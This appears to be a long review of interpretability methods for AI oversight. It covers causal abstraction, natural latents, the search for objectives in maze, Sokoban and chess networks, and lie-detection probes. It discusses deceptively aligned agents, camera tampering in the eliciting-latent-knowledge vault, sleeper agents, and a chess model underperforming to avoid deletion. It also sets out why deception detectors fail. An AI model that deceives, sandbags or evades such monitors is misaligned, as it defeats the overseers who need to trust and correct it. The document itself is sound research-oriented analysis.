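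But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can
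- no layer loses information about the input
- every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output
- the network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps
- the network gives the right answers

Under these assumptions, an activation identifies the input that produced it. An unlimited map can therefore work out the input, determine what the algorithm would do, and choose an activation that makes the network output the same thing. The map carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to supply a different activation for each input.

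The theorem shows that such maps exist but not that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names occur. With a flexible enough map, they reached almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They could also fit the algorithm to small trained models that never learned the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do what the algorithm does.

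One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of a linear map rose during training roughly as the model's performance did, as one would hope if the map revealed something the model had learned. They found this intuitively persuasive but could not justify it formally. But there is evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and an inspector who allowed only linear maps could miss those. As with probes, a weak map misses information that the network uses, while a strong one can compute the answer itself.

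Even a linear map can be too permissive. In the adding network with the unused units, we can define S as the middle unit minus the last one, which equals x + y. If we take S from the source and keep the last unit as it was in the base, the middle unit becomes the source's x + y plus the base's z, and the output is 12, as the proposal predicts. The prediction holds for every pair, although the network adds all three numbers in one step and never adds z to a stored sum. The test passes because the map brings in z from a unit that the output ignores. No rotation of the three units passes the test perfectly, so restricting the search to rotations would avoid this mistake.

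Another reply is that a map should work on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on sentences with entirely new names, accuracy was low. Requiring maps to pass this kind of test is probably the better safeguard for alignment, because people want a high-level description to predict what a model will do in new situations. But the new inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs, since in the other experiments the maps did well on held-out inputs that resembled the training inputs.

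### Several explanations for one network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several different algorithms give this result. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it could check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is, then combine the answers.

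Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Each circuit is a part of the network that computes XOR perfectly without the rest. On average, each had more than 500 consistent interpretations as logical steps. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. Most of these explanations are incompatible with each other, since they propose different steps or put the same steps in different places.

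Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, but did not bring it down to one.

These are toy networks, and the result may not apply to language models trained on vast and varied data. Méloux and colleagues accept this but say someone would have to show why the problem goes away. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify a single correct one either, because many are equally simple, and a difference of one neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. They think it may help to require an explanation to account for the whole state of the network, including the parts it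 leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test.

They also consider a more relaxed view, on which an explanation only has to be good for prediction and control. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results, and this does little harm. For an alignment proposal, the harm depends on how the explanations differ. An inspector who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous objective can accept many explanations if they all include the same objective. But if half of them describe an agent that goes to doors and half describe one that goes to red things, the inspector has learned very little. Retargeting the search is more demanding because developers have to edit the goal in a particular place, and explanations that include the same goal may still locate it in different places.

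### Natural latents

Causal abstraction tests a variable's role in a computation. A high-level description also gives the variable a name, such as "door" or "honesty", and people will use what they know about doors or honesty to predict what the model does next. Some of those predictions will be wrong if the network's concept only partly overlaps with theirs. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* calls faithful translation between a network's concepts and human ones the central challenge of interpretability, and notes that nobody has a precise account of what human concepts are.

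Wentworth thinks researchers make this harder by deciding in advance where concepts must be. They assume the natural units are neurons, directions, or simple components of the weight matrices, mostly because these are easy to measure. When these units respond to several unrelated things, researchers may conclude that the network is hopelessly complicated. He thinks they have just chosen the wrong units and need a theory that identifies the right ones. His preferred alignment plan, retargeting the search, depends on such a theory.

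The hope behind this work is that many different kinds of minds will come to use roughly the same concepts if they learn from the same environment, an idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's main illustration is a gas. Tiny uncertainties about the molecules grow until the total energy is almost the only fact about their initial state that helps predict the distant future. A much more intelligent system would face the same limit unless it knew the initial state almost perfectly, so it would have reason to use the same summary. He also mentions that evolution has produced many biological structures that people can understand, although nothing selected for that. The gas example is convincing for physical quantities, but it is less clear that anything similar makes different minds agree on what counts as honesty.

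Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell have tried to state exactly when translation is possible. A latent is a variable that a mind uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. *Natural Latents* (2025) calls a latent natural if it meets two conditions. For observations in two parts, A and B, and a latent Λ, the exact conditions are:

- *Mediation.* Once Λ is known, A and B carry no further information about each other, so I(A; B | Λ) = 0.
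- *Redundancy.* Either part is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | A) = 0 and H(Λ | B) = 0.

Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, two widely separated regions have the same temperature, so you can work it out from either one. Once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other.

The conditions guarantee translation because a variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. Suppose that a variable N in a network satisfies mediation, and a person's concept P satisfies redundancy. Someone could then compute P from A alone or from B alone, and the two answers would always agree. But once N is known, A and B are independent, and so are the two answers. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. P must therefore be fixed once N is known, so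 the person's concept can be worked out from the network's variable. If both variables meet both conditions, the translation works in both directions. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions, no other kind of latent guarantees this.

Causal abstraction lacks this kind of guarantee. A researcher can usually find some map from activations to a human concept, but the theorem gives conditions under which the correspondence follows from the data and doesn't depend on how cleverly the map was constructed.

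Real observations rarely meet the conditions exactly. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* explains that one percent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. If two cameras film the same coin and each occasionally shows the wrong side, neither determines how the coin landed. The theory therefore depends on approximate versions of the conditions. One error term measures the agreement between A and B that the latent fails to explain, and another measures what B still reveals about the latent once A is known. The theorems tolerate small errors of both kinds. They also assume that the person and the network make the same predictions about the observations, but there is no comparable guarantee if that assumption is slightly wrong.

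Natural latents have two further limits that matter for alignment. First, people often care about things that ordinary observations don't determine, such as whether someone is sincere, and these may fail the redundancy condition. Second, a latent is natural only relative to a particular body of data. For the agent trained on red doors, "door" and "red thing" are the same variable, and the translation between them fails only when a maze has a blue door.

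## Can a network's objective be found inside it?

The most useful high-level description of a model for checking alignment would name its objective. In *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation*, Colognese asks whether an overseer could solve the alignment problem if they could read every objective a model has, during training and after release. He mostly ignores practical difficulties in order to examine the ideal case.

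### Oversight of objectives

Building a factory or making a scientific discovery takes a long series of well-chosen actions. The proposal depends on Colognese's claim that a system can bring about such an outcome only if something inside it already corresponds to that outcome. This objective exists some time before the result, which gives an overseer a chance to intervene.

To use that chance, the overseer needs three abilities:

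- *Detection.* The overseer can find all of a system's objectives, including any that form after release, before the system achieves them.
- *Evaluation.* The overseer can tell whether pursuing those objectives would lead to good, bad or irreversibly bad outcomes.
- *Control.* The overseer can shut the system down in time.

Irreversibly bad outcomes include any in which the overseer loses control, for example because the system deceives the overseer or disables its own off-switch. An overseer with all three abilities would notice that the system aimed to escape control before it escaped, and so would still be in control when the next bad objective appeared. This prevents the worst outcomes, but to make the system useful, the overseer also has to write good objectives into it or train it until it has them. The overseer also has to keep watching unless there is some way to verify that the system's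 objectives will stay good.

Given these abilities, the conclusion follows almost by definition, so the proposal depends on its assumptions, and Colognese doubts that they hold exactly as stated. One assumption is that a system can't escape control unless it has an objective to do so. But a system might cause great harm as a side effect of pursuing a different objective. The overseer would then have to foresee the side effect, and Colognese admits that evaluation is hard. A predictive model might show the overseer a video of people who look happy without showing that someone is forcing them to look that way. His fallback is to allow only objectives simple enough to evaluate and to shut a system down when it adopts any other.

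Timing is another weak point. A capable deceptive system might make its objectives unreadable, so Colognese argues that the overseer must detect any objective to deceive before the system can hide it. The detector therefore has to work throughout training, because if it misses one such objective, the overseer can't trust any later reading.

### What an inspector would look for

*Internal Target Information for AI Oversight* explains why an agent should contain information about its target. A thermostat that measures a room's temperature can't choose between heating and cooling unless it also contains information about its target temperature. Similarly, an agent that compares plans needs a way to score their predicted outcomes that favours its target. The argument is convincing, but it doesn't show what form the information takes.

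The criterion by which an agent selects its actions, which Colognese and Jose call its internal objective in *High-level interpretability*, their 2023 agenda, could be the function a chess program uses to evaluate positions or just the fixed number inside a thermostat. They expect an objective to have two properties:

- It contains variables that carry information about features of the current input related to the target, such as where the cheese is in this particular maze.
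- The agent's action-selection mechanism uses it.

For example, an AI that was trying to remove its off-switch would probably need to track where the switch was and how people guarded it. An inspector could change those details in the AI's input and see which parts of its internals responded.

Colognese and Jose hope to extend their list until it includes both necessary and sufficient properties of objectives. An inspector could then rule out any part of the network that lacks a necessary property, and could identify an objective by finding the sufficient ones. An overseer who wants a guarantee that a network has no dangerous objective depends mainly on the necessary properties. Colognese and Jose acknowledge that the two properties they propose are weak. An agent's knowledge of where the cheese is has both properties but is not an objective.

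In *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents*, Colognese works out on paper where the objective would be in two very simple agents. One is a thermostat built from a network with two hidden units. If T is the room's temperature and T* is the target, the units compute

h₁ = max(0, T* − T) and h₂ = max(0, T − T*)

The thermostat heats the room if h₁ is at least as large as h₂ and cools it otherwise. With a target of 20 degrees, the number 20 appears as a constant in both units. But if someone doubled every number in these units and halved the weights that follow them, the constant would become 40 and the thermostat would behave exactly as before. An inspector who read only the constant would then get the target wrong. The target is the temperature at which the units switch over, and finding it requires reading each unit's constant and weight together.

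The other agent is a mouse that has to reach a star in a maze. It imagines the result of each possible plan, scores it and picks the best. If the mouse is at (mₓ, mᵧ) and the star at (sₓ, sᵧ), the score is

V = −(|mₓ − sₓ| + |mᵧ − sᵧ|)

V is −5 when the mouse is at (2, 3) and the star is at (5, 1), and it reaches its maximum of 0 when the mouse is on the star. No single weight or activation contains the instruction "go to the star", but an inspector who had isolated V could discover the target by searching for the inputs that make V largest. Colognese thinks the hardest part would be finding V in a real network and recognising that it scores outcomes.

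### Probing the maze networks

Colognese and Jose then experimented on real networks that guide a mouse through mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares. Other researchers had trained these networks to study goal misgeneralisation, in which a model stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The task in training was to reach a piece of cheese. One network was trained with the cheese anywhere in a region of 15 by 15 squares, and it learned to go to the cheese. Another was trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner, and it learned to go to that corner and ignore cheese placed elsewhere. A third network, with random weights, served as a baseline.

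They trained linear probes on each layer's activations, using about 1,500 pictures of mazes. The most informative probes used the activations at a single location in a layer to predict whether an object was there, a task on which guessing would score 0.5.

Colognese and Jose predicted that the cheese's position would be easier to read from the later layers of the cheese-seeking network than from those of the other two networks, which don't need it. This was true in both the middle and later layers. Probes on the random network also did better than guessing, probably because its layers preserve much of the original picture.

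They then gave the cheese-seeking network mazes that also contained a red gem. They correctly predicted that the positions of the cheese and the mouse would be easy to read in the middle and later layers, and that the gem's position would not. The gem's low scores might have reflected a weakness of the probes, which also found it harder to locate than the cheese in the raw picture. But the mouse was even harder to locate in the raw picture, and the later layers represented it clearly. The gem's position was also about as hard to read in this network as in the random one. Training therefore probably taught the network to track the objects it needed and not the gem. The probes alone can't show that the network acted on those positions, though other researchers had already redirected it by editing its activations.

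Finally, Colognese and Jose turned the probes into a crude detector. They imagined an overseer who has trained a network to seek cheese and worries that it seeks the gem instead. The overseer lets it take one step in each of 1,500 mazes, trains probes on the recorded activations, and shuts it down if the gem scores higher than the cheese. The cheese scored higher, so the network passed. This result was correct, but watching the mouse's behavior would have been enough to reach it.

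They were open about what the detector can't do.

- It can't tell an objective from its opposite. A mouse that avoids cheese needs to know where the cheese is just as much as a mouse that seeks it.
- It misses "go to the top right". All the networks kept track of the corner's position, so a probe for the corner didn't single out the network that goes there.
- It needs a list of candidates. The overseer has to suspect the gem before probing for it.

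*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers terms that help separate seeking from avoiding. Believing that it is hot outside and wanting it to be hot outside are different attitudes to the same proposition, and they affect action very differently. A probe for the cheese can detect the proposition that the cheese is in a certain place, but not the network's attitude to it. Inspectors need to know the attitude to distinguish a model that knows about a dangerous outcome from one that is trying to cause it.

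The failure with the corner is especially serious because the corner-seeking network is the misaligned one, having been trained to find cheese. Its developers could have suspected from a low cheese score that it lacked the objective they intended, which might be reason enough to discard it, but they wouldn't have learned what it was pursuing. And if a network sought cheese for now as part of some larger aim, the cheese would score highly and the network would pass the check.

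Colognese considers another kind of probe, which would learn to predict the outcome an agent will bring about. Researchers could then study the probe to see what information in the network it relied on. But a deceptively aligned agent brings about the outcomes its overseers want while they collect data, so the probe would learn those outcomes instead of the agent's real objective. The overseers might still notice a change in the same part of the network when the agent switched to its own objective, but they would then have very little time to act.

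Jose had earlier tried to locate a network's objective by retraining the network to change it. That attempt failed for a different reason, as the retraining also changed the network's learned habits. He suggested training many copies on unrelated rewards and combining the changes, so that the irrelevant ones might cancel out, but he did not test this.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

Researchers have since made more progress on finding plans than on finding objectives, largely by studying networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

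Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban network that had learned from rewards alone, without a built-in planner or model of the game. For every square on the board, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square, yet it did far better than a probe given the square on the raw board.

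Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board and saw connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, as if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

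They also changed the network's plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. Using vectors from the probes, they edited the activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as the way to go. They counted an edit as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route.

| What the edit redirected | Vectors from | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
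|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The player | Random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box | Random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes worked too, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the network less likely to take it. Vectors from trained probes worked much more often, which is good evidence that the network acts on the plans the probes detect.

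In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan in a similar network without probes. The network stores its activations in 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. In 59 of these channels, a high number means that a box or the player will move in a certain direction from that square. When they erased the values these channels carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The larger number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because doing this to a random 37 of the 59 still lowered the share by 41.3%.

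Editing the channels directly also gave better control over the network than using probes. Edits to the channels for box movements changed the network's action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for probes. For the player's movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

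They then explained how the weights build a plan. Small filters extend each route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The researchers put this explanation to a demanding test by using it to work out how to make the network solve a larger board. The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but it solved a 40 by 40 level when they strengthened the filters by a factor of 1.4.

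Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agents with learned internal optimisation exist, which was still a hypothesis when Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019. They also report a small mismatch between the network's objective and its training reward. The reward fell by 0.1 with every step, so shorter solutions scored higher, but the channels that hold the plan don't record its length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route tends to connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers were able to exploit this to make it take a longer one. The network therefore behaves as if it had a preference for short routes, though none is stored inside it. This is harmless in Sokoban, but it means that even a complete description of a network's objective can leave out something the network usually does.

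The plans found in these studies could give an overseer early warning. If a network plans to push a box somewhere it shouldn't, the overseer can see the route before the box moves. But a plan doesn't reveal the goal behind it. Every Sokoban level has the same goal, which the researchers knew from the start, so they never had to infer it. If a deceptive agent planned to behave well until the end of training, its plans would look harmless for most of that time, unless the overseer could read them all the way to the end.

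### Evaluation and choice in a chess network

The chess network Leela is a second example of planning, and a useful one here because its evaluation of a position can disagree with its choice of move. There is good evidence that it looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues replaced Leela's activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this in layer 10, on the square where Leela's following move would land, the average effect was like cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Doing the same on the most important unrelated square was, on average, like cutting it from 50% to about 37%. They also checked that their probe for the following move wasn't working out the move by itself. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the probe was right only 15% of the time, far less often than on the trained network.

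Leela also has a separate output that estimates who will win, which is as close as a chess network comes to a readable objective. Sandmann and colleagues tested this output on the puzzles in which Leela's middle layers find the winning move and its later layers override it. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the output favoured the position after the correct move over the position after the move Leela chose. The training signal doesn't explain the wrong choices either, because it would have placed an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move if these positions had come up in training.

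Leela can therefore evaluate the outcomes correctly and still choose the worse move, probably because it tends to play safely. An overseer who read the evaluation and treated it as Leela's objective would wrongly expect Leela to win these positions.

### One objective, many drives or a character

Colognese and Jose's search makes sense only if a capable model has an objective that inspectors can separate from the rest of the model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that an agent that appears to have a fairly simple goal will represent that goal explicitly, at least if the goal is complicated enough and the environment varied enough. The usual argument is that no agent can store a ready-made response to every situation in a complex world, so it has to work out what to do, which requires a goal. Jose thought it plausible, but not certain, that any model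 capable of long-term deception would need such an objective. If so, the search would have the best chance of success on the most dangerous models.

The opposing view is that training produces many separate drives, each active in certain situations. Together they could earn a high reward even if no part of the network represented the reward or any other overall goal. Evolution similarly selected people for reproduction, yet they pursue food, status and company, often at the expense of having children. Leela's habit of safe play fits this view, since it competes with look-ahead and sometimes overrides it, but the Sokoban network is closer to the first view. Both networks are small and each plays only one game, so neither is a good guide to how a general-purpose model is organised.

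Developers first train language models to predict text by a vast number of writers, and then train them to respond as one particular assistant. Some researchers take a third view of these models, that any goals belong to the character the model is currently playing and the network underneath has none of its own. Language models do plan, for instance by choosing a rhyme before they write the line that leads to it, but a short plan like that is compatible with all three views. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise for a goal.

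Overseeing a model's objectives would be simplest if the model had one separable objective. An overseer who found it would know what the model was aiming at in every situation, as long as the objective stayed the same.

If a model has many drives, the overseer needs to know what activates each one and which one determines the model's behavior when they conflict. Drives that look harmless alone might cause harm in combination, and a drive that no test had activated would be easy to miss. But such a model might be less capable of deceptive alignment, which requires pursuing one aim over a long time and in very different situations.

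If the goals belong to a character, a reading describes only the character that was active at the time. The overseer would also have to find out which other characters the same weights can produce and what would trigger them. The overseer would learn less from inspecting the network before release, and continuous monitoring would matter more.

It is not always clear whether an agent has one objective or several. Colognese describes a maze agent that pursues either cheese or a gem, depending on a variable outside the function that scores outcomes. One could say the agent has two objectives or one objective with a switch, and he suggests counting the switch as part of the objective. An overseer who examined the agent only while it was set to cheese could identify its current target correctly without learning that it could also pursue the gem.

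## Can a detector tell when a model is deceiving or withholding what it knows?

An overseer who can't find a model's objective could ask the model about it, and examine the model's internals only to check whether the answer is honest. A similar check would help when people ask a model questions about the world that they can't answer themselves. Eliciting latent knowledge is a different task from lie detection, because it means getting an answer the model may never have given rather than judging a statement it has made.

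### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains the problem with an imaginary vault whose machinery is operated by an AI to protect a diamond. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each one, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video people rate best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, yet produce a video that looks perfect. To predict the video from a tampered camera, the AI must somehow have worked out that the camera would stop showing the real room, but the people rating the video don't have that information.

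An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply training answers only for cases they understand. At least two very different reporters would give the right answers in all those cases:

- A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks through those points for the diamond.
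- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

The translator and the simulator disagree only when someone has tampered with the camera in a way that people can't detect, and people can't label those cases correctly. The training data therefore don't favour the translator, just as mazes with only red doors don't favour "reach a door". If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the data favour the simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes.

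Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any training strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure. They don't show that training would usually produce a simulator. They think it's plausible that translation is the most natural way for a reporter to answer, since the predictor has already interpreted the scene.

In 2022 Burns and colleagues tried to build a detector without human labels. They searched a language model's activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, with one clearly higher than the other. Truth has this property, but so does whether a typical person would agree with the statement, which is what a human simulator tracks. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy the condition. In their experiments, unsupervised methods tended to find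 the most prominent feature, which wasn't always the truth. Most detectors tested since then learn from labelled examples.

### How a deception probe works

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential probe of this kind in 2025. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt it in these steps:

1. Put the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest.
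2. Record the model's activations at one layer as it processes the statement, leaving out the statement's ending.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the activations. This gives a direction w for which w·h tends to be higher when the activation h comes from the dishonest version.
4. Score a new response by averaging over its T tokens: s = (1/T) Σ w·hₜ
5. Set the threshold so that only 1% of responses to ordinary requests score above it.

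Both halves of a pair contain the same statement, so the probe can't succeed by recognising false sentences. It learns how the instruction changes the activations, and its designers hope that a model that deceives without such an instruction will show a similar change.

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported values from 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception that were not in the training data. They also reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from individual token scores instead of each response's average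 score. When they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive responses in a role-playing test.

A high AUROC can also hide poor performance at low false-alarm rates. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

Low false-alarm rates matter because most responses are honest. Suppose one response in a thousand is deceptive, and a probe catches 73% of these with 1% false alarms. Out of 100,000 responses, it would flag 73 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones. That may be acceptable if another test can sort the flagged responses with little effort, but a flag alone would be weak evidence of deception.

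### What the probe has learned

A probe that separates honest from dishonest instructions might be tracking truth, obedience, or the character the model is playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted the characters' false answers as lies because those answers contradicted the ones the model consistently gave outside those roles.

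When the model gave true answers as itself and false answers as a character, most probes told them apart well. But a probe could do this by detecting which character the model had been told to play. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore put both the true and false answers after the character's instructions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. A version trained on stories about deceptive characters fell from 0.941 to 0.819.

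They then created conflicts between truth and other properties. For example, they told a model to answer in square brackets and compared the correct answer "(13)" with the incorrect but obedient answer "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on this test, apparently because they rated obedient answers as more truthful. The other probe did well here but ranked answers largely backwards in the first test with characters.

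Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on examples in which following instructions meant giving a false answer. It scored 0.976 when both answers came after the character's instructions, and it stayed above 0.9 in the character tests on all three models they studied. This is encouraging, but they designed the training data to remove the confusions they already knew about. On one model, an earlier probe passed all three tests for such confusions and still scored 0.171 with the characters, so other confusions probably remain.

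*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how an ambiguity like the one in the vault can arise in a trained language model. The model learned to tell an ally the value of a secret bit and to tell a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either one. When Jayabahu applied the probe to conversations with rivals, its AUROC at the final layer was 0.006, almost perfectly backwards.

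A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there, even though an inspector might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth. But the prompt contains the bit, so this probe may only be reading a copy of the input. Training it also required correctly labelled lies, which people can't supply in the cases where they most need a reporter.

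No single choice of training data seems to suit every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the instructions used to train them explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best all-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception after testing improved it by 0.108. Organisations that know what kind of deception to expect can benefit from choosing a probe to match, but an inspector looking for an unknown objective may not know which probe to choose.

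### Detectors on unfamiliar lies

Wider tests in 2025 were mostly discouraging for probes. On Liars' Bench, a collection of models that lie on instruction or because of their training, the Goldowsky-Dill probe performed close to chance in many settings. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of a study Anthropic published in November 2025, compares techniques for making models honest and for detecting their lies. It reports that simple techniques worked best across the study's five test settings. Training models on general examples of honesty raised their honesty from 27% to 65%. Asking a model separately whether its own statement was a lie gave AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88.

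The models in Anthropic's study had learned to lie, but apparently not to keep up the lie in a separate conversation. A model with a consistent plan to deceive would have a reason to lie in that conversation too, so self-classification might fail on the models that are most important to catch.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained whole language models to recognise their own lies. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. In one, a chess-playing model chose a weaker move after being told it would be deleted for playing too well. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies it included, but only to 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the untrained model. A detector trained on models that denied one ability could recognise when they pretended to lack another, but one trained on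 factual lies didn't work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting.

Some of these failures may be due to the labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model review their examples, about a quarter of the labels changed.

### Which examples are lies?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector. The dangerous case is strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. The paper describes three ways an apparent example of this may be something else.

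- *Reflex.* A stick insect misleads predators without intending to. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may similarly have learned a fixed response, without trying to make Alice believe anything.
- *Role-play.* In a scenario from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the model plays a guard who has to conceal a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with dialogue and stage directions, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.
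- *Changed belief.* When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If the instruction really changed what Gemini believed, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake and not a lie.

The same difficulty affects earlier successes. In 2024 Anthropic researchers built a probe for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appears. They derived it from the difference in a model's activations between answering "yes" and "no" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probe was good at detecting when these models were about to misbehave. Smith and colleagues doubt that this was strategic deception, since the models may have been responding to the trigger by reflex. The Anthropic researchers left open whether the method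 would work on deception that arose naturally.

To label an example correctly, researchers need to know what a model believes and wants, and they usually have to infer both from its behaviour. We can often guess what an animal wants and then infer its beliefs from what it does, but with a language model we are usually unsure of both. If the model only converses, we also have little other behaviour to check its statements against.

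Researchers can label some answers as deceptive by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly reliable. But relying on such labels would count deception as honest whenever the model didn't write down its intent, and a detector could score well just by recognising written plans to deceive. Researchers can also train a known belief into a model, but they still have to check whether the model holds it.

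Smith and colleagues allow that a detector trained on simple lies might already work on strategic ones, but nobody could show that it did. Different kinds of deception may also have nothing in common inside a model. Similarly, a chess program can often win with the same tactic without representing it anywhere, because it chooses each move through a separate search.

### Models with verified beliefs

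Cooney and colleagues responded by training 13 models whose beliefs they could check. In its chain of thought, each model reasons about a hidden fact or habit, which it then denies in its answer. One kind believes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but claims not to know the user's gender when asked. Versions built on two base models behaved as intended in 60% and 78% of cases on average, on new tasks that required the belief only indirectly. Models trained to do badly at maths in English reasoned about doing badly on 94% of new maths problems.

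They compared the Goldowsky-Dill probe with two other detectors. Their own Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads its activations as it answers. The third detector asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a statement and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers, without looking inside the model. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

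| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, lies on instruction | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

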